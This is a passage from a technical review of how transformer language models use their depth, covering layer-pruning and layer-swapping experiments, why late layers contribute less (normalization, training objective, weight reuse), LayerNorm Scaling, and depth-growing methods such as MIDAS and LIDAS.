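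The healed Llama 2 models kept most of their MMLU accuracy until 45–55% of their layers were removed, then fell abruptly to chance. The drop came at about 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. A simpler method, deleting the deepest layers but keeping the last one, worked almost as well after healing, but without healing it quickly brought Llama 2 70B close to chance. Much of the initial damage came from the mismatch between the layers on either side of the cut, because light training on general web text could repair it.

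The healed models' loss on web text rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, with no jump where MMLU scores collapsed. The deleted layers had therefore helped to predict ordinary text, even where removing them had little effect on MMLU scores.

On GSM8K and HellaSwag, Llama 2 70B got worse with any amount of pruning. Gromov and colleagues considered whether deep layers matter for reasoning or whenever a model has to write many tokens before answering. To test this, they had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU. Accuracy again stayed flat over a range of pruning, which they took as initial evidence for the reasoning explanation. But the intact model scored only about 43% this way, compared with about 69% when it answered directly. Its written reasoning wasn't helping, so the test gives little evidence about tasks where the reasoning has to be right.

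### Swapping and reordering layers

Deleting a layer removes both its own contribution and the input that later layers may need from it. Swapping two neighbouring layers keeps both contributions but changes what each layer reads. In the normal order, the stream after the pair is

$$h + c_l(h) + c_{l+1}\big(h + c_l(h)\big),$$

and after a swap it is

$$h + c_{l+1}(h) + c_l\big(h + c_{l+1}(h)\big).$$

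Layer $l+1$ can no longer use anything layer $l$ wrote. If it needed that result, the swap should do harm.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, then tested the models on a million tokens of text without fine-tuning. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. But intervening on the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting, so most neighbouring layers seem to depend little on each other for next-token prediction, though layers further apart could still depend on one another.

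These results are compatible with the strong effects that Csordás and colleagues found among early layers, because a later layer's contribution can change a lot without changing the top token. Lad and colleagues also averaged over all tokens, which can hide a layer that matters for only a few of them.

They propose that models process text in four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
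|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early attention concentrates on the previous five tokens, and deleting the first layer is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | Build features from the context | The logit lens shows little progress toward the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into next-token predictions | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint and peak about 85% of the way up |
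| Residual sharpening | Remove features that are no longer useful and adjust confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them in the last layers |

The last two stages resemble refinement, but deleting layers doesn't distinguish them from feature engineering, because models are robust to deletions on both sides of the midpoint. The boundary between feature engineering and the later stages depends instead on the logit lens and on which tokens a neuron's output favours. Both can miss predictions stored in other directions. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy and say that several stages can happen at once.

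Larger changes to layer order hurt some tasks more than others. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rearranged the middle layers of the 32-layer Llama 2 7B without retraining it. Running these layers in reverse or random order hurt less than skipping them, so layers still contribute useful information when they receive unfamiliar input. Replacing them all with copies of the centre layer did the most damage. The middle layers therefore do different things, even though they can use one another's output.

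Sun and colleagues also ran the middle layers in parallel on the same input and passed on the average of their outputs, so none of these layers could use another's output. Performance declined gradually on most benchmarks but steeply on GSM8K, which suggests that maths depends on some layers using the results of others. The experiment doesn't show where in the model this happens, because the parallel layers came from both halves.

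Feeding the average back through the same parallel layers several times improved the results, as it should if some layers need others to prepare their input. But there is a simpler explanation. The average of $M$ outputs is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_l \big(h + c_l(h)\big) = h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_l c_l(h),$$

so ten parallel layers together add only a tenth of what they would add in total. About ten repetitions would restore the lost length. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of repetitions was roughly proportional to the number of parallel layers, which is what this explanation predicts. Adding the contributions instead of averaging them would show whether repetition does anything more.

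### The same questions, scored in different ways

How important a layer appears also depends on how researchers score the model. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B and scored the models on MMLU in three ways. Two methods compared the model's probabilities for the possible answers, and the third had it write an answer. Only the first few layers mattered much to the probability-based scores, but deleting middle and deep layers also substantially lowered the score when the model had to write.

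They found similar differences between tasks. The drops below are in percentage points, from deleting one layer.

| Task | Model | Scoring | Layers that matter most | Largest reported drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a value by its key | Llama 3.1 8B | Probabilities | First few | 80 |
| HellaSwag | Llama 3.1 8B | Probabilities | Early | 30 |
| MathQA (maths with answer options) | Llama 3.1 8B | Probabilities | Early and middle | 6 |
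| GSM8K | Qwen 3 8B | Written solution | 6, 23 and 35 | More than 50 |

Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers, and reasoning on middle and deep ones. Their results support this better for Qwen than for Llama. On GSM8K with written reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B was most sensitive to losing shallow and middle layers. So was a version distilled from DeepSeek's R1, although it was slightly more robust to losing deeper layers. In the earlier skipping experiments, Llama's late layers were also weaker than Qwen's.

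Results on HellaSwag conflict. Song and colleagues could delete any one middle or late layer while hardly lowering the score, whereas Gromov and colleagues saw an immediate decline when they removed blocks from Llama 2 70B. The two studies used different models and also removed different numbers of layers at once.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, compared the two kinds of task in Mistral 7B after deleting eight attention sublayers or eight MLPs:

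| Accuracy or score | Full model | Eight attention sublayers deleted | Eight MLPs deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| Average of five multiple-choice tasks | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| Average of five generation tasks | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |

The MLPs hold many more weights than the attention sublayers, so the two removals differ in size. In both cases, though, the multiple-choice results barely reflect how much worse the model gets at generating text.

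### Why ranking survives when writing fails

A multiple-choice test that compares only the answer options marks a model correct if the correct option scores highest among them. For example, after layers are removed, the correct answer, B, might still score 2 higher than A, C and D, but 1 lower than a line break. The test would mark the model correct, although the model would produce a line break if it wrote its most probable token.

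He and colleagues point out that the softmax can turn small changes in scores into large changes in probability. Increasing the gap between two tokens' scores by 1 multiplies the odds between them by about 2.7, even if the list of scores points in almost the same direction as before. When they deleted one layer at a time and kept the text fixed, the scores stayed similar but the probabilities often changed considerably.

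Experiments on another kind of pruning also show correct answers ranking just below wrong ones. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) set half of Qwen 3 8B's individual weights to zero and asked it the same questions in multiple-choice and open form. Of the Swahili questions that the original model answered correctly in both forms, the pruned model answered 39% correctly only as multiple choice. When the pruned model failed in this way, the first token of the correct answer typically ranked third or fourth across all languages. When the model always chose the top token, pruning reduced the share of correct answers from 46.9% to 37.8%. But the share of questions with at least one correct answer among ten random samples hardly changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%.

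Errors also accumulate as a model writes. If a deletion causes a fatal mistake on one token in 1,000, independently of the others, the probability that a solution has no fatal mistakes is $0.999^{200}$, or 82%, for 200 tokens and 0.03% for 8,000 tokens. Real models can correct some mistakes, but they can also repeat them, because each written token becomes part of the input.

### Long reasoning after pruning

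Removing layers therefore easily damages models that reason at length. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, pruned Qwen 3 8B and s1.1-7B, a Qwen 2.5 model fine-tuned on long solutions. Qwen 3 8B's MMLU accuracy declined gradually as they removed more layers, but its AIME 2024 score was near zero once they had removed 10% of them.

The experiments also varied how long the models could think, from 512 to 8,192 tokens. The intact models benefited from more thinking, but Qwen 3 8B gained little from it with two or three layers removed. The effect of removing one layer is less clear, because the paper describes it both as a collapse on AIME and as largely preserving the benefit of longer thinking. Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions helped the more heavily pruned models but did not restore their original performance.

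The pruned models often got stuck in loops. With one layer missing, s1.1-7B correctly found the prime 17 in an AIME problem, then kept repeating the same sentence about divisibility by 17. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) also found loops in pruned reasoning models, though the pruning apparently removed individual weights rather than whole layers. At 70% sparsity, Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 were roughly three to six times as likely as their unpruned versions to go from making progress to looping.

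A pruned model can lose little accuracy but generate many more tokens to reach its answers. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), a pruned model lost 1.9 points on GSM8K, while its average thinking grew from 386 to 799 tokens. On AIME, it lost 14 points. The model may have made up for weaker forward passes by using more of them, which works only as long as the extra text keeps leading toward the right answer.

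### Arithmetic errors on the first token

Accumulated errors can't explain a failure on the first token. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested for such failures in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only whether the model gave the correct digit the highest probability. Deleting single layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B substantially reduced accuracy across 200 such problems. This fits the finding that an MLP just past the middle of that model performs addition. The model must do two operations, the second using the result of the first, before it writes anything, so deleting a layer could damage a result that higher layers use at the same position.

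Shrestha and colleagues also found that repetitive text and wrong answers don't always occur together. Deleting layer 24 of Mistral made it add rambling text after valid answers without lowering its task scores. Near the sharpest score drops in Qwen and Llama, the text stayed largely fluent but contained mistakes such as 32 × 6 = 364. In Qwen, deleting layer 23 greatly increased the number of mismatched parentheses in code.

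Shrestha and colleagues then removed a quarter of the layers from several models and fine-tuned them on answers written by the intact versions. Llama kept nearly 90% of its accuracy on classification tasks but only 63.4% on generation. Even retraining all the remaining weights on GSM8K solutions raised Llama's score from 0.9% to only 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen reached 65.2%, compared with 89.4% before pruning. More training might close more of the gap, and they do not claim that recovery is impossible.

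*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) found that the same few layers remained critical for maths after different kinds of further training, and for both easy and hard problems. This is consistent with the depth score not rising as problems get harder, but deleting layers cannot show whether they do the same work on every problem.

### Necessary layers and reusable results

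If deleting a layer lowers the score, the model in its present form needs that layer to do the task. The lower score doesn't show whether the layer adjusted the current prediction or produced a result for a higher layer or a later position, because losing either can cause a wrong answer.

In Qwen 3 8B, layer 35 is one of the three layers whose deletion cut GSM8K accuracy most. It is the last of the model's 36 layers, which are numbered from 0, so no other layer can use its output. The model still fails many more maths problems without it, because a wrong token changes the text the model continues from. A layer can therefore be essential for written reasoning without producing an intermediate result that other layers use.

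A model may keep its score after a layer is deleted even if the original model used that layer's results, because the remaining layers may duplicate those results or have learned to compute them during healing (the fine-tuning after deletion). Llama 2 70B's high MMLU scores with half its layers removed show that a shallower model can answer those questions, but not that the original model didn't use the deleted layers.

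Pruning studies could come closer to separating the two roles by using the test on future tokens. Researchers would delete late layers only while the model processes the first part of a fixed, correct solution, then score the model on the rest.

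## Why late layers contribute less

If a model can lose many of its late layers with little damage on some tasks, something in its design or training must limit what those layers do. Three causes are plausible. First, normalization may make it hard for a late layer to respond to or change the residual stream once its norm has grown large. Second, the training objective may reward fine adjustments to each prediction more than computing results that later tokens could use. Third, a late layer can't use a skill that training has stored in an earlier layer, because each layer has its own weights.

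### How a growing stream weakens deep layers

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes the smaller contribution of late layers to the pre-norm design. The argument starts from the variance of the stream, $\sigma^2$, which measures how widely its numbers are spread. If the numbers average roughly zero, $\sigma$ is about the stream's length divided by the square root of its number of entries, so the variance grows with that length.

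A pre-norm sublayer turns the stream $x$ into $x + f(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$, where $f$ is attention or an MLP. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of each output number with respect to each input number:

$$J = I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)}{\partial x}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the input passing through unchanged. The second term is the sublayer's response to a change in the stream, and it shrinks as the stream grows because normalization preserves the stream's direction but not its length. Adding (0, 1) turns a stream of (3, 4) by about 6 degrees, but a stream of (30, 40) by only 0.7 degrees. LayerNorm, the older normalization that also subtracts the mean, can stretch a small change by at most its gain divided by $\sigma$, according to *KiteNorm* (2026). So if all layers have similar weights, the Jacobian approaches the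 identity as $\sigma$ increases.

Sun and colleagues multiply the layers' Jacobians to bound how strongly the output $y_L$ of the whole stack can respond to its input $x_1$:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_L}{\partial x_1}\right\| \le \prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\left(1 + \frac{A}{\sigma_l} + \frac{B}{\sigma_l^2}\right).$$

The derivation treats $A$ and $B$ as constants, though they depend on the model's weights and size. If $\sigma^2$ grows exponentially with depth, the product stays below a fixed number however many layers the model has. Sun's team concludes that the deepest layers then do almost nothing except pass on their input. In a trained Llama 2 7B, they found that the Jacobians look more like the identity in deeper layers.

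### What the derivation assumes

Exponential growth is hard to reconcile with the rest of the derivation. If the weights are similar in all layers, every sublayer adds a vector with about the same standard deviation, $b$. The standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations, so $\sigma$ rises by at most $b$ per sublayer and $\sigma^2$ grows at most quadratically. The paper's abstract describes the growth as exponential, but its lemma only places it between linear and exponential. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives linear growth for pre-norm models.

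The variance can grow exponentially if later layers write longer and longer vectors, as they do in GPT-2 XL. But then $A$ and $B$ also grow with depth, and the layers' influence need not fade. With equal weights, a layer's response to the stream still falls, but only roughly as $1/\sqrt{l}$ if the variance grows linearly and as $1/l$ if it grows quadratically. Layer 60 would then respond between a third and three-fifths as strongly as layer 20.

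The derivation also assumes that the stream and the weights follow independent normal distributions with mean zero, and that attention spreads almost evenly over all positions. These assumptions fit an untrained network better than a trained one, where an induction head may attend almost entirely to one token. Much of the growth in variance comes from what the model learns. In a 130-million-parameter model that Sun and colleagues trained, the variance in deep layers grew substantially only after 2,000 training steps, and it reached about 175 in the last layer even when they started from smaller weights meant to limit it.

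In principle, training could also make up for the longer stream. To keep a relative contribution of 0.2 while the stream becomes five times longer, a layer has to write a vector five times longer. Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, discourages this. It acts much like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If a layer makes its output matrix five times larger, that matrix's part of the penalty rises 25-fold, so training keeps the larger weights only if they improve predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Weight decay could therefore preserve a disadvantage of late layers that training would otherwise remove.

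The best evidence that normalization matters is a comparison of two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalized. One used pre-norm, and the other used post-norm, which normalizes the stream itself after every addition. In the pre-norm model, removing almost any layer after the first hardly affected accuracy on easy science questions. In the post-norm model, the early layers were dispensable and the deep ones were critical. Both models had the same training objective, so the objective alone can't make late layers dispensable. But as in other pruning experiments, the post-norm model's deep layers could matter only for refining the current prediction.

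### Why the middle needs another explanation

None of this predicts a sharp drop halfway through the layers, because depth matters in the derivation only through $\sigma$, which changes gradually. Even if the variance grew by 10% per layer, a layer's response would fall by about 17% between layers 38 and 42, and by the same share over any other four layers. So there must be another reason why Llama's layers write shorter vectors past the middle.

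Other findings also limit what normalization can explain. Qwen 3 32B uses pre-norm too, yet its late layers make large contributions. In Llama 3.1 70B, late layers affect the current prediction about as much as early layers do. A stream with a large norm should weaken this effect as well as the effect on future tokens, because the model normalizes the stream before making the current prediction.

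A layer whose Jacobian is near the identity can still add a large vector. For example, a layer that adds the same long vector to every stream has a Jacobian of exactly $I$. The Jacobian measures how much a layer's contribution depends on its input, so the account fits the weak interactions among late layers better than it fits their short contributions.

Much of the normalization account also applies to OLMo 2, even though it normalizes each sublayer's output instead of its input. Its stream still accumulates contributions of limited length. If the stream doubles and the sublayer's raw output doubles with it, normalization removes the difference, so a fixed change in the stream again has about half as much effect.

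### LayerNorm Scaling

To limit the growth of the stream, Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalized input of both sublayers in layer $l$ by a fixed factor:

$$\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{scaled}}(h_l) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l).$$

The method leaves the input to layer 1 unchanged, halves the input to layer 4 and divides the input to layer 64 by eight. It adds no trainable weights. In the 130-million-parameter model, it kept the variance in the deep layers below about 25.

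In their main experiments, they trained models of four sizes with and without the scaling. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Pre-norm | With LayerNorm Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 |
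| 1 billion | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |

In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the scaling lowered the final loss from 2.69 to 2.50. After fine-tuning on common-sense questions, the 1-billion-parameter model with scaling averaged 44.9% over seven benchmarks, compared with 43.0% for plain pre-norm. Removing deep layers from the scaled 130-million-parameter model reduced accuracy more than removing them from the ordinary one.

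An older method, which initializes the MLPs with smaller weights in deeper models, achieved 60–70% of the gain from LayerNorm Scaling. It lowered perplexity to 26.04 at 130 million parameters and 20.98 at 250 million. Combining the two methods worked slightly worse than LayerNorm Scaling alone.

It is also unclear why shrinking a deep layer's input would strengthen that layer. If the weights stayed the same and all contributions were perpendicular, layer $l$ would add a vector of length $b/\sqrt{l}$. The residual stream would grow very slowly, but the relative contribution of layer 60 would be about 0.06, compared with 0.13 without the scaling. Any increase in late layers' influence must therefore come from how the scaling changes training.

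Multiplying the sublayers' outputs by the factor limits the stream's growth more directly than scaling their normalized inputs, but it worked less well at 130 million parameters. Its perplexity was 26.53, only slightly better than plain pre-norm. In an image model, however, scaling the outputs raised accuracy, while scaling the normalized inputs lowered it. These results support LayerNorm Scaling as a training method more than they support variance as the cause of weak late layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that the method did not improve the use of depth in its experiments.

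### Depth, sparsity and variance

Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, tested the variance explanation on a wider range of models. They first trained models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers of the same width, and scored how well each used its layers in three ways:

- **Causal score:** skip each layer and average the relative change in what later layers add, then divide by the square root of the number of layers.
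- **Permutation score:** swap every possible pair of layers and average the relative change in loss.
- **Usefulness score:** replace each layer with the best linear approximation to it, and count the share of layers for which this raises the loss by more than 10%.

As depth increased, the variance at the last layer rose and all three scores fell. Part of the decline in the causal score comes from how it is calculated. Dividing by the square root of the number of layers makes the score of a 32-layer model 39% lower than that of a 12-layer model with the same average effects.

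The usefulness score, the share of layers that a linear map can't adequately replace, is easier to interpret. All 12 layers of the shallowest model counted as useful, compared with 18 of 32 in the deepest, so 20 extra layers added only six useful ones. Perplexity improved only from 13.72 to 13.47, although the deepest model had about 2.6 times as many parameters. The size of the decline in this share is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives the 12-layer model a score of 0.75, or 9 layers.

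Muhtar and colleagues then varied sparsity, a term they use broadly for anything that reduces how many weights or connections are active in the computation. Weight decay pushes weights toward zero, and training on longer texts leaves more attention weights close to zero. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with many smaller ones and uses only a few of them for each token.

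| Change | Perplexity | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0 to 0.1 | 15.63 → 14.83 | 0.75 → 0.81 |
| Weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 | 14.83 → 15.55 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| Training texts from 256 to 2,048 tokens | 18.51 → 14.51 | 0.69 → 0.81 |
| Training texts from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens | 14.51 → 16.30 | 0.81 → 0.75 |
| Sharing keys and values in groups of 16 heads | 14.52 → 14.47 | 0.81 → 0.87 |
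| Ordinary model to mixture of experts | 14.52 → 13.82 | 0.81 → 0.94 |

The variance fell in every row, but layer use improved in only four of them, so lower variance is not enough to make a model use its layers well. The team calls the two rows without improvement cases of over-dampening and suggests that too little variance restricts what the model can do. That may be right, but if both high and low variance can be harmful, the explanation is hard to test unless it also predicts which level is best.

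The differences are small too, since a rise from 0.75 to 0.81 in a 16-layer model is one additional layer. The two models also differed in more than sparsity. The mixture-of-experts model had about seven times as many weights as the ordinary one, though it used a similar number for each token.

In the first row, the model was trained without weight decay, so late layers could grow larger weights without penalty. Yet it used its layers slightly less than it did with moderate decay, which counts against weight decay as the main reason late layers contribute less. Weight decay could still be part of the cause, because the scores cover the whole stack and weaker early layers could offset stronger late ones.

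Finally, the team compared 16-layer and 32-layer models with 1.2 billion parameters each. Doubling the depth alone lowered average accuracy on two benchmarks by 0.5 points and usefulness from 0.75 to 0.53. After they added longer texts, stronger weight decay, shared keys and values, and experts, the 32-layer model scored 4.6 points above the 16-layer one, and its usefulness returned to 0.75. Deep models evidently don't have to waste as many layers as the plain 32-layer model did. But each of these changes can also improve predictions for other reasons, so the accuracy gain doesn't show how much better the model uses its depth.

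### Predicting the question and reusing layers

The training objective might explain why late layers would work on the current prediction in particular, which normalization doesn't explain. A language model learns to predict every token, including many that it can't know in advance. In "What is 17 × 23?", nothing before the 17 determines that number, so the model can at best match the probabilities of the numbers that might appear there. This may take up layers that could otherwise work on the answer.

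Separate weights could also limit depth, whereas a model that runs the same layers repeatedly has every skill available at each repetition.

Csordás and colleagues tested both ideas on DeepMind Math, a set of math questions with definite answers. They compared a standard transformer with MoEUT, which reuses its layers and also contains a mixture of experts. Each had 244 million parameters. They trained one version of each model to predict the question and the answer, and another to predict only the answer.

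All four models did well on problems like those in training. Their accuracy differed much more on a test of longer sequences of multiplications and divisions than they had seen:

| Model | Trained to predict question and answer | Trained to predict only the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

Leaving the question out of the prediction objective helped both models, but MoEUT gained 27 points and the standard transformer only 7. Reusing layers, as MoEUT does, helped only with this change. When the models also had to predict the question, MoEUT did 5 points worse than the standard transformer.

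To see how much depth the models used, the researchers applied residual erasure, which shows the last layer at which an answer still depends on each token. Models that didn't learn to predict the question used more of their layers for the answer. MoEUT used more of its depth even when it learned to predict the question, although the effect was stronger when it didn't.

The evidence for this is limited because the researchers inspected only four examples. The scores also don't entirely support it, since MoEUT with question prediction appeared to use more depth than the standard transformer but solved fewer of the longer problems. Using more layers therefore didn't guarantee a more general method. MoEUT's advantage in the other condition could also come partly from its experts, because Muhtar and colleagues found better layer use in mixture-of-experts models that don't repeat layers.

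All the models trained from scratch used more layers for later steps, including the standard transformer that predicted the question. This means that neither separate weights nor having to predict every token makes fixed depth inevitable. Llama has both features but did not use more layers for later steps, so the difference must involve something else, such as its size or training text. DeepMind Math consists entirely of problems with calculable answers, while a long calculation within one pass may only rarely help a model predict web text.

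### Fine-tuning on arithmetic

Unsuitable training text may not be the whole problem, because further training on arithmetic did little to correct it. When Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, the apparent gain in depth was marginal, since it was mostly confined to the last tokens before the answer. In most examples, the fine-tuned model didn't show the deeper processing of later steps that the models trained from scratch did.

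This makes it unlikely that Llama already had a deeper method and only needed practice with the task to apply it. It doesn't show which part of pretraining prevented it from learning one. A model that already has a shallow method for arithmetic can lower its loss by improving that method, so fine-tuning may never lead it to learn a different one. The result also comes from a single small model, and a larger model or longer training might give a different result.

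The training objective and the lack of shared weights may therefore both help explain why late layers contribute less in models trained on ordinary text, as may normalization and the text itself. To separate their effects, researchers would have to train models of equal size on the same web text, changing one factor at a time, and repeat the layer-skipping experiments on future tokens.

Csordás and colleagues point out that the answer matters for models designed to reason by passing their internal vectors through the same layers several times instead of writing out steps. If the architecture causes the fixed depth, such designs may solve the problem. If the training objective causes it, repeating layers won't be enough. MoEUT's 36% when it also had to predict the question is slight evidence that the training objective is the cause.

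## Training models whose late layers matter more

Researchers can test more directly why late layers contribute less by training models differently and repeating the earlier measurements on them. Some have changed how a network gains layers during training, and others have changed the connections between layers. Late layers became more influential in several of these models, but whether the models also performed better depended on the method and the task.

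### Growing a network from the middle

Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2024) introduced MIDAS, a method that adds layers to a network during training, in *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning*. Training begins with one small block of layers. After a set number of steps, MIDAS copies the block in the middle of the network and inserts the copy beside the original. The two blocks are identical at first and become different as training continues. MIDAS repeats this step until the network reaches its full depth.

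An older method grows a model by copying its last block. Saunshi and colleagues' method, MIDAS, copies the middle block instead, because the last layers of a transformer do a different job from the others. Their results support this choice. A conventionally trained 24-layer model scored 23.5 on maths word problems. With the same growth schedule, copying the last block gave 17.3 and copying the middle block gave 29.0. In their largest model (8 billion parameters), MIDAS raised the score from 34.9 to 43.1, although the loss was slightly worse (1.844 compared with 1.841).

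In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues looked for the reason. They trained a 32-layer model with 360 million parameters on 200 billion tokens, and a 24-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters on 400 billion. Their grown versions gained four layers at a time. They also proposed a variant, LIDAS, which copies the four layers around the exact centre of the network. If an eight-layer network with layers 1 to 8 grows to twelve layers, the new orders are:

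- **MIDAS:** 1 2 3 4, then copies of 1 2 3 4, then 5 6 7 8
- **LIDAS:** 1 2 3 4 5 6, then copies of 3 4 5 6, then 7 8

The grown models needed about 23% less computation than the conventional ones, because they were shallow for much of their training. The table also includes models trained with LayerNorm Scaling. The "reasoning primitives" are simple artificial tasks, such as continuing a repeated list of words or finding the value of a variable in a list of assignments.

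| Model | Loss | Word problems | Reasoning primitives | Word problems after extra maths training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360M, conventional | 2.18 | 3.7 | 30.1 | 8.1 |
| 360M, MIDAS | 2.18 | 4.4 | 28.2 | 13.4 |
| 360M, LIDAS | 2.16 | 4.4 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| 360M, LayerNorm Scaling | 2.16 | 2.9 | 31.4 | 8.5 |
| 1.7B, conventional | 1.96 | 13.8 | 34.8 | 23.3 |
| 1.7B, MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1 | 40.9 | 24.0 |
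| 1.7B, LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6 | 47.3 | 24.6 |
| 1.7B, LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0 | 44.4 | 17.8 |

At 360 million parameters, the gains on word problems before the extra maths training are too small to mean much. When Kapl and colleagues repeated the training with a different random seed, LIDAS scored 2.6 and the conventional model scored 3.1. The gains at 1.7 billion parameters are larger, but after all the models had trained further on mathematical web pages, most of the advantage on word problems disappeared, while the advantage on the primitives remained.

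### How the grown models use their layers

At 1.7 billion parameters, both grown models had higher depth scores than the conventional model on MATH and MQuAKE, meaning that the layers that influenced later predictions were closer to the output. The pattern was less consistent in the smaller models, where LIDAS did not have a higher depth score than the conventional model on MQuAKE.

Kapl and colleagues also used a tuned lens to measure how accurately the answer to a variable-assignment task could be read from the residual stream at each layer. The conventional 1.7-billion-parameter model was close to its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. This shows that the grown models' late layers matter for the current prediction, but only the depth score indicates that later tokens use more of what the upper layers compute.

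The middle of a grown network repeats a pattern every four layers. Skipping the second layer of a four-layer block disturbs later computation most, often in the layer directly above. The third layer directly uses the output of almost every earlier layer. Each layer has its own weights, but the network behaves somewhat like MoEUT, which runs the same layers repeatedly. Copying layers may help because it lets the model reuse a skill learned at one depth at another.

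Kapl and colleagues found that swapping single layers did little harm to any of the models, except near the input. When they swapped larger groups of neighbouring layers, the conventional model quickly got worse, but the grown models tolerated swaps of up to four layers fairly well. Swapping eight-layer groups from the middle reduced the conventional model to chance, while the grown models stayed above it. Reversing the order of four consecutive layers hurt the grown models far more than swapping groups did, especially when the four layers spanned two blocks.

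The blocks may tolerate swaps either because they repeat the same step or because they work independently. If two blocks each double a number, for example, they turn 3 into 12 in either order, although the upper block depends entirely on the 6 it receives from the lower one. The higher depth scores favour repetition, since independent blocks would have little effect on later computation.

### Independent tests of LayerNorm Scaling

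In the models that Kapl and colleagues trained, LayerNorm Scaling had the opposite of its intended effect. It lowered the depth score at both sizes, and predictions approached their final form at earlier layers. Skipping a late layer disturbed later computation even less than in the conventional model. At 1.7 billion parameters, LayerNorm Scaling worsened performance on word problems. But it raised the score on reasoning primitives by almost 10 points, more than MIDAS did, which shows that a model can improve at some reasoning tasks while its depth score falls.

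Kapl and colleagues suggest that the benefits of LayerNorm Scaling fade in larger models, but Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, found that it lowered the loss from 2.545 to 2.464 at 6.7 billion parameters. Training length may matter more than model size. Srivastava and Kanan's 6.7-billion-parameter models trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, whereas the 1.7-billion-parameter models in the growth experiments trained on about 235. Still, the benefit doesn't disappear quickly with longer training. At 80 tokens per parameter, Srivastava and Kanan's 1.3-billion-parameter models averaged 50.9% accuracy with the scaling and 48.0% without it.

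The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is another possible explanation. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that LayerNorm Scaling worked best at five times the best learning rate for ordinary pre-norm. Changing the rate also changed the measured behavior of the layers in models with LayerNorm Scaling. Kapl and colleagues list a single learning rate for each model size, which may have put their LayerNorm Scaling models at a disadvantage.

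Training can also undo much of the scaling. In a 24-layer model, the method multiplies the last layer's input by about 0.2. But in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, normalization's learned gains grew and offset much of this reduction. With the gains included, the multiplier for attention inputs never fell below about 0.75 of its value in the first layer. Any benefit the method had in that model therefore probably did not come from keeping the inputs to late layers small.

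### Several streams or a choice of earlier outputs

Two newer designs change the residual stream itself. Hyper-connections give each token position several residual streams, four in the DepthBench experiments. Let the columns of the matrix $H_k$ be the streams after sublayer $k$, and let $F_k$ be the sublayer's attention or MLP. The update is

$$H_k = H_{k-1}A_k + F_k\big(\mathrm{Norm}(H_{k-1}\alpha_k)\big)\,\beta_k^{\top}.$$

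The weights in $\alpha_k$ determine how much of each stream the sublayer reads, and those in $\beta_k$ determine how much of its output goes to each stream. The matrix $A_k$ mixes the streams. All these weights can vary with the input. With a single stream and every weight equal to 1, the formula becomes the ordinary pre-norm update. With several streams, the model can keep a result in one stream while other sublayers write to the rest, so a much later layer can read that result without the outputs added in between.

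Attention residuals replace the running sum with a weighted average. Let $v_0$ be the embedding and $v_i$ the output of sublayer $i$. Sublayer $k$ then reads

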